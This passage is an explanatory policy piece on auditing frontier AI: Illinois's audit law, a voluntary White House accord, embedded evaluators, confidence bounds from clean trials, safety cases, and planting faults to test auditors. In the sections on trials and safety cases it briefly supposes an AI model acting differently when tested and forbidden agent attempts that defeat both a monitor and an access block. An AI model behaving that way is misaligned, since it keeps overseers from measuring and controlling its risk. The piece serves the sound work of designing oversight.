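At level 2, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that this would cost $1 million or more. Their estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1 and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels, whose entries are predictions.

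### Audit requirements as of December 2026

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits by law. An Act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026 requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the requirement as a first, with no counterpart in California or New York, though WTOP News reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough.

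The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Violating the Act carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

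The audit checks compliance. A developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the auditor reports whether the developer has done so and how good its internal controls are. The developer sets its own risk thresholds, so passing the audit does not mean the thresholds are low enough.

The developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The ban on payment by result removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be. In Gujarat, assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund removed that reason.

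TechNet, an industry group, objected that Illinois would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. TechNet's concern is fair, since without common standards one company could look safer than another because its auditor was less strict.

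The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

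On 3 December, the White House announced dates for these commitments. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by that January date. A separate federal task force was due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

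These dates make the number of companies that have hired an auditor an obvious headline metric. All six companies could have hired one by the new year, before any auditor has examined a model.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company on a continuing basis. Amodei proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to having them whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same. Neither commitment is legally binding on its own.

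| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider | What the outsider checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | The developer | Compliance with the law and the company's own framework | In law, audits begin in 2028 |
| White House accord | The company | Whether controls and monitoring work | Voluntary, auditors due by 31 December |
| Embedded evaluators | Not fixed in law | Depends on the access the company grants | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI |

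An evaluator present all year could notice changes between yearly audits and observe internal use. They might have recognised the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, but would have needed access to the agents' messages and the right to raise the matter outside the company. Long contact can also make evaluators sympathetic to the people they evaluate, and a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it.

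### How many clean trials a rare disaster requires

Even an honest auditor with full access cannot confirm a very low risk from a modest number of tests. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of disaster, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

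If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05 (about −3.0). After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 trials if one fails.

Anthropic's search for breaches covered 141,006 test runs. Even if it had found none, the company could have claimed with 95% confidence only that the breach rate was below about 1 in 47,000.

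The bound also assumes the trials are independent. Suppose a tester reaches 300,000 trials by running 1,000 prompts 300 times each. If the model always fails on certain prompts and never on the others, the repeats add no information. The tester effectively has 1,000 trials and a bound of 0.3%, which is 300 times weaker than the bound from 300,000 independent trials.

Reviewers can also miss failures. If they notice only half, the tester needs 600,000 apparently clean trials to support the same claim. If the model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, no number of test runs will produce a valid bound for ordinary use.

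A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may be too high for an AI agent that carries out 10 million tasks a day, because it would fail about 100 times a day. Showing that driverless cars have a death rate below one per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles of driving without a death. The risk of losing human control over AI is even harder to measure, because nobody can run the world many times and count how often it happens.

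### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When direct trials are impossible, a developer can try to show that several things would all have to go wrong for the system to cause harm. Aviation and nuclear power use similar methods. Auditors at level 2 would check most or all parts of a developer's safety case.

Suppose a disaster requires an AI agent to attempt something forbidden, a monitor to miss the attempt and a final block on the agent's access to fail. The developer tests each part 300 times without a failure, so each has a probability below 1%. If the parts are independent,

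**P(disaster) < 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million**

The developer needs 900 trials for this argument, while a direct test of the same claim would take 3 million. Confidence is a little lower than in the direct test, because the chance that three separate 95% bounds all hold is only about 86%.

The bound depends heavily on the parts failing independently. If one in ten forbidden attempts uses a method that defeats both the monitor and the block, the bound becomes 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. That is a thousand times worse than under independent failure, and testing each part separately might never reveal the shared weakness. A model that recognised tests could undermine all three results.

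A safety case also covers only the dangers its authors thought of, and few existing benchmarks can reveal the ones they missed.

A written argument is still useful because reviewers can challenge its assumptions one at a time. A safety case for the tests behind Anthropic's breaches would have had to state that the models had no internet access, and an auditor could have checked that claim by trying to connect.

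### Testing the auditors

A regulator can estimate how much auditors miss by planting faults. Suppose officials hide 20 known faults in a company's test systems, with the company's agreement, and the auditor finds 15 of them along with nine real ones. The auditor's detection rate is about 75%, which gives

**estimated real faults = 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12**

The auditor has therefore probably missed about three real faults. With only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 51% to 91%, so there could be between about 10 and 18 real faults.

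This method assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Officials can only plant the kinds of fault they can imagine, and a fault that a company has hidden is likely to be harder to find. The estimate of 12 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

An AI regulator could also adapt the repeat readings used in Gujarat by asking a second team to redo part of an audit without seeing the first team's results. But if both teams use the same benchmarks, they may agree because they miss the same problems.

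Brundage and colleagues propose that, at level 4, testers also attack the verification equipment to see whether it can be fooled. They recommend a body that would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the American board that supervises the auditors of public companies. This body would give auditors a reason to be accurate, but only if it could find out when they were wrong. It may not find out for years that an auditor missed a risk of AI catastrophe, whereas a company's collapse can expose a bad financial audit.

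The metrics need checking, as do the people who use them. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology proposes regular independent reviews of whether each metric still tracks the risk it stands for. Warning signs include scores that suddenly approach the maximum, leading systems that become hard to tell apart, and benchmark gains with no matching improvement in real use. Detecting the last sign requires good data on real use, but the essay cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that found monitoring of real use underdeveloped.

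The essay also proposes that benchmarks expire unless someone shows that they remain valid. This would keep regulators from relying on outdated tests, but scores from the old and new benchmarks would not be directly comparable. Running both benchmarks on the same models for a time would help a regulator tell whether later scores differ because the models changed or because the test did.
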